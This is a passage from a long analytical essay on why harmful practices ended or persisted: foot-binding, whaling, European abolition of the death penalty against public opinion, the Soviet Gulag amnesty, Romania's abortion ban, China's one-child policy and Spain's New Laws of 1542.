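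Pamphlets, officials, new fashions and factory yarn all travelled inland along the same roads and rivers, so showing that villages near a railway stopped binding first doesn't establish which of these caused the change. The cause is disputed even in Tinghsien, now Ding County. Mackie uses Gamble's figures from there as an example of how quickly a convention can collapse, while Bossen and Gates studied the county again and attribute the change to industry.

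The best evidence would come from places that had only one of the suspected causes. If Mackie is right, villages that intermarried should have stopped binding at the same time, soon after a pledge society formed, even if homespun yarn still sold well. If national honour was decisive, the families of officials and students should have stopped first, whatever work their daughters did. If Bossen and Gates are right, binding should have ended wherever cheap yarn arrived, with or without a campaign, and lasted longer where girls made goods that factories did not yet undersell.

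Nobody has comparable surveys for the coastal cities, where families seem to have stopped in the first two decades of the twentieth century. The first anti-foot-binding societies appeared before foreign yarn was important, and machines spun only about a quarter of China's yarn by 1911. Rosehadshar concludes that the campaign probably ended foot-binding years or decades earlier in the cities than it would otherwise have ended, but that economic change made its end nearly inevitable everywhere. This is plausible, but the claim of near-inevitability relies partly on a guess that factory employers would eventually have preferred women who could stand comfortably.

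Foot-binding therefore does not settle the strong form of the hypothesis. If the practice secured girls' labour, a substitute for their yarn did come first in many villages. But if it secured a respectable marriage, families gave it up with only one another's promises to replace it. A defender of the strong form could call those promises a substitute, but then any agreement to stop would count as one, and no case could refute the hypothesis.

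### Petroleum and the whales

Kerosene helped to end the old American whaling industry by replacing whale oil in lamps, but the industry was already in trouble when drillers struck oil in Pennsylvania in 1859, which is where the popular story begins. *Whale blubber and horse manure* points out that whale oil production fell about a decade before the fleet reached its largest size, which means that whalers were trying as hard as ever and finding fewer whales. During the American Civil War, Union whalers stayed in port for fear of Confederate raiders. By 1865 kerosene had taken so much of the market that returning to the hunt was hardly worth the investment.

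Whaling then grew again, in other countries and on a much larger scale. *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales* (York, 2017) argues that fossil fuels increased the killing. Blue and fin whales swim too fast for crews in sailing ships and rowing boats to catch them often. Ships with engines could chase them, and from the 1920s factory ships could process them at sea off Antarctica. Chemists had also learned to harden whale oil into fat for margarine and soap. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century, and the yearly catch peaked in the 1960s, a hundred years after kerosene became widely available.

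York's finding refutes the idea that a substitute is enough to end a practice. It does not count against the strong form, which requires only that a substitute come first. It limits the weak form, because the technology that supplies a substitute can also make the old practice cheaper. Suppose the price of the oil from one whale falls from 100 to 50, while the cost of catching the whale falls from 80 to 20. The whaler's profit still rises from 20 to 30.

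### The moratorium and the whaling that continues

Whaling states set up the International Whaling Commission under a 1946 convention, but for years its catch limits were too high to protect the whales. Britain and the Netherlands gave up Antarctic whaling in the 1960s, when too few whales were left to make it profitable. In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. After a decade of campaigning by environmental groups, the Commission voted in 1982, by 25 to 7 with 5 abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from 1986.

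By then, manufacturers could use vegetable oils in margarine and soap, and most of the states that voted for the moratorium had no whaling industry to lose. The weak form predicts that governments will find it easier to act under these conditions. But the scarcity of whales would also have made governments readier to act, because an industry has few jobs left to protect once it has destroyed its supply.

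Whaling for meat did not stop. Norway was not bound by the moratorium because it had formally objected, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland resumed in 2006. Japan kept hunting under scientific research permits, but in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that its Antarctic programme did not qualify. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Shops in all three countries sell plenty of other meat, so the lack of a substitute cannot explain why whaling continues. Supporters defend it as a tradition and a national right. Foreign criticism helped turn Chinese reformers against foot-binding, but in Japan and Norway it seems to have given some people a patriotic reason to support whaling.

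Britain's ban on a profitable slave trade refutes the strong form, that a substitute has to come first, but neither foot-binding nor whaling provides a clear counterexample. The evidence better supports the weak form, that a substitute helps, though the measured effects are modest. In the Chinese villages, girls' earnings from textiles were associated with foot-binding ending about five years later, a short delay for a custom many centuries old. The arrival of factory goods may have had a larger effect on whole villages, which a comparison between individual girls would miss. Whaling suggests that a substitute helps most when it replaces everything people still want from a practice without making the practice cheaper, a condition that also applies to substitutes for meat.

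## The end of the death penalty in Europe against majority opinion

West Germany abolished the death penalty in 1949. Britain suspended it for murder in 1965 and made the change permanent in 1969, and France abolished it in 1981. In all three countries, most people wanted to keep it. Prison had long been available as an alternative to execution, so a new substitute does not explain the timing. Condemned prisoners also had no more leverage than suspects under torture. A few hundred legislators made the decision, and no government held a referendum on it, unlike in Switzerland, where male voters had to approve women's suffrage.

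### West Germany

In September 1948 a Parliamentary Council with 65 voting members began work on West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. Early drafts kept the death penalty. Lane (2005) recounts in *Death Penalty* that Hans-Christoph Seebohm surprised a subcommittee on 6 December by proposing to abolish it. Seebohm had run industrial enterprises under the Nazis and now led the small, far-right German Party. The Western Allies were still executing war criminals. They executed 284 at Landsberg prison alone between November 1945 and June 1951. Seebohm equated these executions with those before 1945 in a speech to the council.

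The Social Democrats had long opposed the death penalty but did not campaign against it, because it was so popular. In a February 1949 poll, 77% of West Germans supported it. Seebohm's proposal made it politically safer for them to back abolition, because it came from the right. The historian Richard Evans, whom Lane follows, argues that more than half of the Christian Democrat deputies believed in executing ordinary murderers but cared more about saving Nazi war criminals. In his view, the clause would have failed without these deputies' votes.

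Beale (2014), in *Public Opinion and the Abolition or Retention of the Death Penalty*, puts more weight on revulsion at Nazi executions and on research suggesting that the death penalty did not deter crime. She notes that scholars disagree about how much Seebohm's proposal mattered. Both accounts may be right, since deputies could have voted for the clause for different reasons. On 8 May 1949 the council passed the Basic Law as a whole by 53 votes to 12, according to KGParl's *Gleichberechtigung als Verfassungsauftrag* (1996). Article 102 reads, "The death penalty is abolished."

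The article did less for the war criminals than its conservative supporters had hoped. The American High Commissioner, John McCloy, said it did not bind him, though he commuted 10 of the last 15 death sentences at Landsberg. It protected ordinary murderers much more effectively, because repealing it required a two-thirds vote in parliament. The Bavarian Party proposed a repeal in February 1950 (Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Wiedereinführung der Todesstrafe*, 1950), and others tried later. From 1954 a government commission of experts was reviewing the whole criminal law, so politicians could tell voters to wait for its advice. In 1960 the commission voted 19 to 4 against restoring executions, according to *How Germany banned the death penalty* (dynomight, 2021), a blog post based largely on a book by the legal scholar Andrew Hammel. That year 71% of West Germans still supported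 the death penalty.

German reformers had come close to abolishing the death penalty several times since 1848, but the date of abolition looks highly contingent. If Seebohm had not raised the issue, or if the Allies had finished their executions by 1948, the Basic Law might well have left the question to parliament, where abolition would have faced hostile public opinion in the 1950s without constitutional protection.

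### Britain

Sydney Silverman, a Labour backbencher and lifelong opponent of hanging, introduced the British abolition bill soon after Labour took office in 1964. On 21 December the Commons approved it in principle by 355 votes to 170, with about 60 Conservatives in favour, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Strong Vote on Capital Bill*. Between 60% and 70% of voters wanted to keep the death penalty. Research on deterrence had influenced MPs, as had recent cases in which the state appeared to have hanged innocent men.

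The government presented the bill as one member's work and let MPs vote as they wished, but it found parliamentary time for the bill and encouraged the Queen to mention it in a speech. The resulting act suspended hanging for five years. In 1969 Labour's leaders brought the final decision forward by a year so that it would fall further from the next general election. Hansard's *Capital Punishment* records a motion by the Conservative Quintin Hogg asking the Commons to deplore this haste because the crime figures for 1969 were not yet complete.

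Duncan Sandys, another Conservative, presented a petition to bring back hanging, which he claimed had a million signatures. The Commons nevertheless made abolition permanent by 343 votes to 185. The Sunday Post's *Hanging outlawed to cheers in Commons* describes the leaders of all three main parties voting in the same lobby. The House of Lords agreed, though the death penalty remained legal for treason and some military offences until 1998.

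### France

French abolition owed a great deal to the lawyer Robert Badinter. In November 1972 he attended the execution of a client. In 1977 he saved another client, Patrick Henry, from execution by arguing against the death penalty itself, as the school textbook publisher Nathan (2020) recounts. François Mitterrand said during the 1981 presidential campaign that he would abolish the death penalty if he won, and after his victory he made Badinter justice minister.

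The cabinet approved Badinter's bill on 26 August. The National Assembly voted for abolition on 18 September by 363 to 117, and the Senate gave its final approval on 30 September. According to the Académie de Versailles, a poll that year found 62% of the French in favour of the death penalty. Unlike the German deputies and the British government, Mitterrand had told voters what he meant to do. But people had many reasons to vote for him, so his victory does not show that they approved of this promise.

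### How politicians could defy the polls

European abolitionists soon realised that they could not persuade the general public, according to the publisher's summary of Hammel's *Ending the Death Penalty*. Attitudes to punishment rest on deep intuitions that evidence hardly changes. The campaigners therefore tried to persuade a much smaller group of lawyers, academics, officials and legislators, who gave more weight to research on deterrence and wrongful convictions. Members of this group also tended to think that representatives should use their own judgement rather than follow their constituents' views.

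In Beale's account, parties in these countries chose their candidates without primary elections, and most voters chose a party rather than a person. German, British and French legislators who had turned against the death penalty could therefore defy their constituents on that one issue at little risk to their seats. The national parliament controlled the criminal law, so opponents of the death penalty had to win in only one legislature.

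The British and French votes on abolition were free votes, in which members could vote against their leaders. Free votes also protected governments, because no party had to take responsibility for the result. Canada's government chose a free vote for the same reason in 1976, when its parliament abolished the death penalty for ordinary crimes by 130 votes to 124, although over 70% of Canadians supported the penalty. Agreement between party leaders probably helped abolition more than party discipline did. Wilson, Heath and Thorpe had all voted against hanging, so British voters who wanted it back had no major party leader on their side.

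### The American reversal

The United States seemed to be moving the same way. Support for the death penalty fell to 42% in 1966, six states abolished it between 1964 and 1969, and executions stopped after 1967. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court overturned the death sentences before it by five votes to four, which in effect invalidated every death penalty law in the country. About half of Americans then supported the death penalty, a smaller share than in Germany, Britain, France or Canada when they abolished it.

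Only two of the five justices in the majority held that execution was always unconstitutional. The other three objected to the procedure, under which juries decided between life and death with almost no guidance, and states could correct that. Within four years, 35 states had passed new laws, and in *Gregg v. Georgia* (1976) the Court accepted Georgia's by seven to two. Executions resumed in 1977. By 1994, public support had reached 80%, and politicians feared the issue. In a televised debate in 1988, the Democratic presidential candidate Michael Dukakis said he would still oppose the death penalty if someone raped and murdered his wife, and reporters concluded that this answer had lost him the debate.

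The legal scholar Franklin Zimring attributes the difference between the United States and Europe to the American history of vigilante violence, especially lynching in the South. According to Temkin's *The Great Divergence* (2015), Zimring argues that many Americans came to see an execution as the community's justice on behalf of the victim, rather than as a display of state power. Opponents of the death penalty then seem to be taking power away from the people. The theory fits the geography well, since death sentences and executions are most common in parts of the South where slavery and later racial violence were most intense. It fits the timing less well, since lynching was a fresher memory in 1966, when support for the death penalty was at its lowest, than in 1994, when it was at its highest.

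The sociologist David Garland notes that Europe and America both once executed people in gruesome public spectacles. According to *On the Death Sentence*, Bunk's review of Garland's book, executions in Europe then became rarer as deportation and prisons became more available, much as Langbein says of torture. Garland attributes much of the later difference between Europe and America to American political institutions, which leave criminal justice largely to states and local voters. The French parliament could abolish the death penalty for all of France, but neither Congress nor the president could abolish it for every state.

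Garland explains why the backlash after 1972 was so fast, but not why Americans wanted executions again. The same institutions had allowed six states to abolish the death penalty while support was falling. Beale lists higher crime rates, sensational news coverage and white resentment of the civil rights movement among the causes of the later rise in support. Race is therefore probably part of the explanation, along with institutions.

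Temkin adds that French reformers attacked all executions as an offence against human dignity, while American lawyers mostly attacked unfair trials, racial bias and painful methods. The American strategy saved many prisoners, but it encouraged legislators to improve the death penalty instead of ending it.

### Whether the law changed minds

Support for the death penalty eventually fell in all three European countries.

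| Country | Support around abolition | Support later |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 77% (1949) | 71% (1960), 50% (1967), 33% (1972), 24% (1986), 15% (2009) |
| Britain | 60–70% (1960s) | Still a substantial majority in 1995, 40% (2022) |
| France | 62% (1981) | 42% (2006) |

Pollsters worded their questions differently, so small differences between these figures mean little. The earliest German figures are especially uncertain because dynomight gives 55% for 1949 in a table but 77% in the text. AMSR's *Is support for capital punishment growing*, the source for the later British figures, also reports that 55% of respondents in 2022 favoured the death penalty for multiple murders.

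Hammel thinks abolition itself did most to turn people against the death penalty. Once abolition becomes law, crime doesn't surge, newspapers lose interest, and only fringe parties keep demanding executions, which embarrasses respectable people who agree with them. Beale cites a study of 17 countries which found that people in countries with the death penalty were almost three times as likely to support it, after allowing for other differences. But that comparison cannot show which came first, since countries with weaker support may have been more willing to abolish the death penalty.

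Alternatively, people may have kept their opinions while younger generations replaced them. The French poll of 2006 found 48% support for the death penalty among people aged 35 to 49 and 32% among those aged 25 to 34, who were ten at most when the law changed. A single poll cannot show whether support in the younger group would rise with age.

In Germany, generational replacement was too slow to fully explain the fall in support for the death penalty. If about 2% of adults died each year and young people took their place, about a tenth of the adult population would have been replaced between 1967 and 1972. Even if everyone who died had supported the death penalty and no newcomer did, support would have fallen by about 10 points. It fell by 17, so some people must have changed their minds.

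It is harder to show that abolition changed public opinion. German support for the death penalty was still above 70% eleven years after abolition and fell sharply only later in the 1960s, when criminal justice in general was becoming more lenient. In Britain, opinion hardly moved for thirty years. Support can also fall without abolition. In American polls it fell from 80% in 1994 to 61% in 2014, about as much as in France between 1981 and 2006, while most states kept the death penalty.

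There is better evidence that abolition kept temporary anger from bringing executions back. In 1980 only 26% of West Germans wanted the death penalty, but Leder (1980) notes in *Einige Anmerkungen zur Problematik der Todesstrafe* that support could rise to 50% or more after a sensational crime. With abolition already in place, such a surge could not easily change the law.

### A condition of membership

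The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, made abolition harder to undo. In 1983 it adopted Protocol 6 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans the death penalty except in wartime, and in 2002 Protocol 13, which bans it in all circumstances. Abolition also became a condition of joining the Council and the Union. By 2014 all 47 members of the Council had abolished the death penalty or stopped executions.

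In western Europe, the protocols mostly protected decisions that national parliaments had already made. A French government that wanted to restore the death penalty would have had to renounce a treaty first, and since 2007 it would also have had to amend the constitution. Politicians could tell angry voters that they were not free to bring it back.

Further east, the requirement to abolish the death penalty before joining European institutions was itself a reason for change. Hammel writes that those institutions, rather than national elites, imposed abolition there, and that majorities in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic still supported the death penalty after the trial of the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik in 2012. This external coercion was milder than sending warships into Brazilian harbours, since a country could refuse and stay outside. Its effect also depended on how much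 a country wanted to join. Turkey abolished the death penalty while seeking membership of the Union, but the United States had nothing comparable to gain.

### The democratic objection

An American article quoted by ayjay (2011) attributes European abolition to political systems that are "less democratic, or at least more insulated from populist impulses". It cites Sweden, where 49% of people in a 1997 poll wanted the death penalty back. The justice minister replied that they did not really want it and were objecting to rising violence. Ministers who can reinterpret a poll this freely can ignore any poll. Treaties that ban the death penalty strengthen the complaint that abolition was insulated from public opinion, because they bind later voters who might have judged differently.

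One answer is that representative government has never required majority public support for each law. In the Commons debate of December 1964, a supporter of abolition said that nobody had demanded "a referendum or a Gallup poll" when an earlier act ended hanging for about five-sixths of murders (Hansard, 1964). Britons could also have voted against the parties that abolished hanging, although this was difficult when all the party leaders agreed.

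A more ambitious answer is that rights should not depend on public opinion. A right that lasts only while most people approve of it gives little protection to a hated prisoner, who is most likely to need it. The American approach has this weakness. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has judged whether a punishment is cruel partly by counting the states that allow it, so it tends to protect prisoners only after most states have already done so.

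This answer assumes that execution violates a right, which many voters denied. The later fall in support for the death penalty does not prove them wrong, because people may have grown used to the law. The risk of executing an innocent person is a stronger argument for abolition, since an execution cannot be undone, while a parliament can restore the death penalty if abolition proves to be a mistake. This argument is weaker for the treaties and constitutional bans, which were designed to make restoration difficult. The Corwin Amendment would have protected slavery by similar means. If rules let a small group overrule the majority to correct a wrong and then make the change permanent, they can also make that group's mistakes permanent.

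### Executions in 2025

When Amnesty International began its worldwide campaign against the death penalty in 1977, only 16 countries had abolished it for all crimes. By the end of 2025 there were 113, and Amnesty International's *Death penalty in 2025* (2026) counts 145 that had abolished it in law or in practice. No country abolished it in 2025, according to Motazedi (2026), in *Amnesty International Global Report (2025)*. Chad and Peru set up commissions to consider bringing it back, while Kyrgyzstan's constitutional court blocked the president's attempt to restore it.

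Executions have risen even though fewer countries carry them out. Amnesty International's *Death sentences and executions 2025* records 2,707 known executions in 17 countries, 78% more than in 2024 and the most since 1981 (Amnesty International 2026). Iran executed at least 2,159 people, about four-fifths of the total, and Saudi Arabia at least 356. Executions in the United States nearly doubled. The total excludes China, where Amnesty believes the state executed thousands more people but keeps the number secret.

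## Reversals by authoritarian governments: the Gulag, China's birth limits and Romania's abortion ban

The West European parliaments that abolished the death penalty had heard arguments against it for decades. The governments of the Soviet Union, China and communist Romania silenced or imprisoned many of their critics and could not be voted out. Even so, the Soviet Union emptied most of its labour camps and China gave up its one-child limit without a change of regime. Romania kept its abortion ban until a revolution overthrew Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had imposed it.

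### Famine and the free press

The economist Amartya Sen has argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a substantial famine. Newspapers report local shortages early enough for a government to respond, and ministers who face elections and public criticism have a strong reason to do so. Relief is usually affordable because a famine seldom threatens more than a small part of the population, whom the state can protect with food or paid work.

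Sen's main example of the opposite is the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign, begun in 1958, to rapidly industrialise China and collectivise its farms. Local officials competed to report record harvests. The state took grain from the villages based on those reports, and many millions starved in what ChinaFile's *‘China’s Worst Policy Mistake’?* calls the worst famine in world history. No newspaper could report the famine and no opposition party could use it against the government, so the government kept its main policies for about three years. India, with elections and a lively press, has had serious crop failures since independence but no famine close to that scale.

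Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the argument. People died of hunger under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen points out that India's elected governments have tolerated widespread chronic malnutrition, which is less dramatic than a famine and embarrasses ministers less. China has remained a one-party state and has had no comparable famine since the early 1960s, so a dictatorship can learn from a disaster, though China's did so only after an enormous number of deaths.

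If Sen is right about both information and incentives, dictatorships should be slow to correct other wrongs, because their leaders hear about the harm late and lose little by ignoring it. The Soviet camps, Romania's abortion ban and China's birth limits allow a rough test of each explanation.

### The release of the Soviet prisoners

The Gulag, the Soviet system of forced labour camps, held about two and a half million people when Joseph Stalin died on 5 March 1953, according to Gregory's *Lenin's Brain*. On 27 March the government announced an amnesty. It included anyone with a sentence of up to five years, anyone convicted of an economic crime, pregnant women, mothers of young children, and the incurably ill, according to *Release of Prisoners from the GULAG* by Seventeen Moments in Soviet History. Tikhonov, in *The End of the Gulag*, estimates that 1.5 million prisoners, about 60% of the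 total, left within three months. Lower estimates run from 1.2 to 1.35 million.

Most political prisoners stayed in the camps because the amnesty excluded people serving more than five years for "counterrevolutionary crimes". The American magazine Time reported this exclusion, but it estimated that the camps held 10 to 20 million people, at least four times Gregory's figure. Foreign critics had to guess at the camps' size because of the same secrecy that protected the camps from criticism at home.

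The amnesty of 1953 began a reversal because the new leaders did not refill the camps afterwards. Russian rulers had traditionally granted amnesties when a tsar died, and Stalin had freed more than half a million people in 1945. Alexopoulos (2004), in *Amnesty 1945*, describes Stalin's camps as a revolving door through which vast numbers of ordinary workers and peasants passed.

That summer, prisoners excluded from the amnesty stopped work at Norilsk in the Arctic and at the coal mines of Vorkuta. More than 16,000 took part at Norilsk, and the authorities killed 57 people when they retook the camp at Vorkuta. More uprisings followed in 1954. In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev, by then the strongest of Stalin's successors, denounced Stalin's crimes in a closed speech to a party congress, and the state released most of the remaining political prisoners. It closed the central camp administration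 in 1960.

### Why Stalin's successors emptied the camps

Tikhonov thinks cost was the main cause of the 1953 release. In 1951 a deputy minister of internal affairs, S. S. Mamulov, proposed moving 1.8 million prisoners from the camps into exile in remote regions, where they would work for low wages. He expected this to save 8 billion roubles a year. The head of the Gulag objected that it would disrupt the projects that used camp labour, free many repeat offenders and require a new penal code, and the ministry rejected the plan. Tikhonov argues that officials kept it ready until Stalin died, since the three weeks between his death and the release were too short to plan one of this size. The mix of crimes was similar in the plan and the release, which supports his argument. People convicted of stealing public property, for example, made up 35% of Mamulov's list and 33% of those freed in 1953.

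The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both lists consisted mainly of thieves and other lesser offenders from the same camps, and almost any release of such people would have produced a similar mix. Tikhonov also says that the ministry and the Gulag administration had wanted radical reform for years, although they had rejected Mamulov's version less than two years earlier. Cost probably made the amnesty easier to accept, but it cannot explain why political prisoners had to wait, since the state had to feed and guard them too.

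Fear within the leadership explains more about the political cases. In his last months Stalin was preparing new purges that might have included any of his colleagues. Within about a week of his death, Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, closed the most prominent cases, including one against a group of Kremlin doctors. The other leaders also feared Beria, so they arrested him in June and later had him shot. He was the last major Soviet politician to be executed, and leaders who lost later power struggles could expect to survive. Mamulov, an associate of Beria, spent fifteen years in prison.

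The prisoners had some leverage because the state needed the coal and metal they produced. The online exhibit *Death of Stalin* says their uprisings contributed to the decision to shrink the camp system further, though the uprisings came after the amnesty and so cannot have caused it. Many political prisoners waited another two or three years for release, which suggests that the uprisings made reform more urgent but did not force it.

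Moral conviction is the hardest cause to test. Khrushchev took a risk by giving his speech, but it also damaged rivals who had been closer to Stalin. If he acted from conviction, it covered only some of the victims, since he condemned the persecution of loyal Communists but defended the forced collectivisation of farming, which had sent huge numbers of peasants into exile. He had also taken part in the purges.

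The Soviet state released its political prisoners sooner than it admitted they had been innocent. Former prisoners needed an official finding of innocence, called rehabilitation, and only a handful obtained one between 1953 and 1956, according to an account published by eesti.ca. Far more succeeded later, especially if they had personal ties to the leaders they appealed to. Children of people who had died in the camps sought the same finding for their parents, partly because their own legal and economic position depended on it. The mass camps ended, but the state continued to send dissidents to labour camps into the 1980s, in much smaller numbers.

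### Romania's abortion ban

Stalin's successors also repealed his ban on abortion, by a decree of 23 November 1955 (*Repeal of the Ban on Abortions*, Supreme Soviet of the USSR). Romania followed with a liberal abortion law in 1957. By 1965 Romanian women were having about 1.1 million abortions a year, nearly twice as many as in 1959, partly because they had little access to modern contraceptives. Nicolae Ceaușescu, who became party leader in 1965, wanted a larger workforce.

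Soare (2013), in *Ceausescu's population policy*, used party archives to reconstruct how Ceaușescu decided to ban abortion. A committee of specialists under the health ministry had proposed moderate limits on abortion, along with birth bonuses, more childcare and longer maternity leave. The party's leaders met on 2 August 1966 and dismissed most of these proposals. A former interior minister complained that bonuses would amount to buying children. Only the prime minister, Ion Gheorghe Maurer, urged caution, saying "we cannot force the family to have more children than it wants to have". Ceaușescu called the existing law legalised prostitution. In September he consulted 32 medical experts, who questioned details such as the age limit but not the ban itself. Soare concludes that Ceaușescu had made up his mind beforehand and wanted the most births for the least money.

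Decree 770 banned abortion except for women over 45, women with four or more children, and a few cases such as rape or danger to life. Horga, Gerdts and Potts report in *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility* that the fertility rate rose from 1.9 children per woman to 3.6 within about a year. It fell to 2.9 by 1970 and 2.2 by the early 1980s, as women found illegal abortions or contraceptives.

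Many of the illegal abortions were dangerous. Maternal mortality rose from 85 deaths per 100,000 live births in 1965 to 169 in 1989, while maternal deaths from causes other than abortion kept falling. *Reductions in abortion-related mortality following policy reform* (Benson, Andersen and Samandari, 2011) attributes 87% of the maternal deaths in 1989 to abortion. According to E-International Relations' *Bodies of Resistance*, official figures show that unsafe abortions killed more than 10,000 women while the decree was in force, and some deaths went unrecorded.

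People who disagree about the morality of abortion can still judge the decree by Ceaușescu's own standards. He told the doctors in 1966 that it would protect women's health, but it made women's health worse. It also didn't keep the birth rate high for long.

The revolution overthrew Ceaușescu on 22 December 1989. Five days later Zori noi (1989), a newspaper in the mining town of Petroșani, printed the new government's law repealing Decree 770. The law also ended state control of typewriters, an official diet programme and rules on how citizens should address one another. In 1990 the maternal death rate fell by half, to 84 per 100,000 births, and the rate of deaths from abortion alone fell from 148 to 58. There were about 315,000 births that year, so roughly 280 more women would have died if deaths from abortion had stayed at their 1989 rate.

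Few reversals have saved lives so quickly. Doctors already knew how to perform safe abortions and needed only legal permission. Giving women an alternative to abortion took much longer, as family planning clinics spread only during the decade after 1990. In 1990 there were almost three registered abortions for every birth. By 2006 abortion caused 5 deaths per 100,000 births.

### China's birth limits

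The Chinese government introduced the one-child policy in 1980 as an emergency measure to slow population growth. The policy was only partly a break with Mao, who had died in 1976. In *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy*, Whyte, Wang and Cai (2015) reject the common belief that Mao consistently opposed birth limits and that the resulting rapid growth left his successors no choice but compulsion.

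Some people inside the system objected from the start. Liang Zhongtang, who taught at a provincial party school, argued for a two-child rule in 1979 and later persuaded the authorities to try one in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province. Supporters of reform pointed to Yicheng's modest population growth as evidence that the one-child limit was unnecessary. The government made exceptions, mainly for rural families and ethnic minorities, but *Population, Policy, and Politics* (Wang, Cai and Gu, 2013) notes that it kept the policy longer than its creators had intended.

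A team of Chinese population researchers formed in 2001 and appealed to policymakers in April 2004, January 2009 and January 2015, according to Brookings' *The End of China's One-Child Policy*. By October 2004, a government planning group of three senior officials and about 250 experts was studying the one-child policy, and a senior family planning official said that a two-child limit would be better (CECC's *High-Level Planning Group Reported To Be Reassessing China's One-Child Policy* (2004)).

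The Chinese government tolerated only some criticism of its birth limits. Yi Fuxian, a critic of the policy, recalls in the Taipei Times (2023) that a state-controlled newspaper printed his call to end population control in 2004 and that the finance minister read five of his reports. When he made the same case in a book in 2007, the authorities banned the book in China.

The officials who enforced the policy had reasons to keep it. Lee, writing for a Chinese business school, counts half a million employees in the family planning bureaucracy and 85 million part-timers, some of whom recorded women's menstrual cycles. Local governments also collected large fines for extra births, as Salon (2012) reported. Lee dates the start of the easing to the merger of the family planning commission into the health ministry, which reduced the bureaucracy's independence. In November 2013 the government allowed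 two children to couples in which either parent was an only child. On 29 October 2015, about eleven years after the first collective appeal, it announced that every couple could have two, and the change took effect on 1 January 2016.

Critics had made moral arguments too. In 2012 local officials forced Feng Jianmei to have an abortion when she was seven months pregnant. Fifteen scholars and businessmen then wrote to the national legislature, arguing that the system violated the human rights guaranteed by the constitution (South China Morning Post's *One-child policy 'violates rights'*). But when the government relaxed the policy the next year, an official cited the shrinking workforce, the ageing population and the surplus of boys, according to CECC's *One Year Later Initial Impact of China’s Population Planning Policy* (2014).

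Those reasons were not objections to the state's right to decide how many children people have, and the government has kept that right in later policy. In 2021 it raised the limit to three and abolished the fines. In 2025 it began paying parents a yearly subsidy for each child under three, and in January 2026 it ended a tax exemption for contraceptives. China has reversed the wrong if it was the one-child limit, but not if it was treating births as a target for the state to manage, since the government still does so and now mostly tries to raise births rather than limit them.

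### Harm that the state can feel

Lack of information explains little of the delay in these cases. Soviet officials knew from their own accounts that the camps lost money. Romanian doctors sent the health ministry many complaints about the decree, and in the 1980s the minister told one gynaecologist that it was illegal to give contraceptives even to women with medical reasons for an abortion. Chinese demographers could publish much of their evidence. During the Great Leap Forward, by contrast, the reports themselves were false because officials could win promotion by overstating grain harvests.

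Sen's point about incentives fits better. The Soviet and Chinese governments acted on harms that also weakened the state, since the Gulag wasted labour and the birth limits shrank China's workforce. The deaths of Romanian women did little damage to anything Ceaușescu's government cared about, and it let them continue for 23 years. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that better reporting alone is unlikely to help victims of a dictatorship much unless their suffering also harms the rulers' interests.

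### Waiting for a new leader

A change of leader can bring reform because the new leader can blame the old one. While Stalin was alive, even a 1949 plan to move prisoners out of the camps in a single region failed. After he died, his successors could free more than a million people without admitting a mistake of their own. Prussia's ban on most judicial torture and the emancipation of Russia's serfs also came under new rulers.

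New leaders who want to act can move very fast because few people can block them. The Soviet amnesty took three weeks and the Romanian repeal five days, whereas British campaigners needed twenty years to outlaw the slave trade. But people must first wait for the old leader to go, and how long that takes depends on his health or his grip on power. If a leader never aged or died, the wait could be permanent.

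China fits the pattern less neatly. In 2012 Salon expected no change to the birth limits until the next leaders took office, and those leaders relaxed the limits within about a year. But the previous handover, in 2002, had brought no such relaxation, and the leaders governed the villages through an enormous bureaucracy. The government had also abandoned the worst policies of the Great Leap while Mao was still alive, so a reversal did not always require a new leader.

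New leaders can also start a wrong as quickly as they end one. China's new leaders launched the one-child policy within four years of Mao's death. Ceaușescu banned abortion within two years of taking power. Doctors and ministers who had doubts could not stop him, and his supporters could not save the ban in 1989.

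## Practices that survived or grew under moral criticism

Romanian doctors complained for years about the abortion ban, but Ceaușescu ignored them. Criticism has also failed where critics had much better access to power. In 1542 critics persuaded the king of Spain to start abolishing a system of forced labour in his American colonies, but he gave way to the settlers within three years. The number of enslaved people in the United States grew nearly sixfold even though the country had elections and newspapers, and industrial animal farming has kept growing in modern democracies. Compulsory sterilisation is even more troubling because educated reformers introduced it.

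### Spain's New Laws of 1542

Many Spanish settlers in the Americas lived off the *encomienda*, a royal grant that entitled a settler to tribute and labour from an Indigenous community. In return he had to protect its people and have them taught Christianity. According to Someda (1981), in *Fray Bartolome de las Casas y el problema de la perpetuidad*, the encomienda was practically a form of slavery within ten years of its introduction on Hispaniola. From 1514 onwards, Bartolomé de las Casas, who had held an encomienda before he became a Dominican friar, demanded its abolition.

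In 1542 Charles V gave Las Casas much of what he wanted. The New Laws, excerpted in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook's *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542*, forbade anyone to enslave Indians in future, even for rebellion. Courts had to free existing Indian slaves unless their owners could prove legal title, but the laws did not end the enslavement of Africans. Officials, bishops and monasteries lost their encomiendas at once. Other holders could keep theirs for life, but nobody could inherit one or receive a new one, so the system would have died out with them. Charles even ordered the pearl fisheries to close if officials could not stop the divers from dying.

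The king also stood to gain, since each encomienda would revert to the Crown when its holder died. But Charles needed people in America to carry out the reform. In Mexico the viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, feared a revolt and postponed the contested articles. In Peru a new viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, tried to enforce them, and the settlers rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro, a brother of the conqueror of Peru. Núñez Vela spent more than 80,000 pesos of royal money on an army that never went into action, as Morales Cama (2018) recounts in *El virrey Blasco Núñez Vela, los encomenderos y los gastos*. His own side betrayed him and put him on a ship to Spain. He escaped and fought the rebels at Iñaquito, where they defeated and executed him. About three months before that battle, on 20 October 1545, Charles had revoked the article that would have ended the encomienda. Holders could now pass their grants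 on for another generation, according to the encyclopedia entry *New Laws of 1542*.

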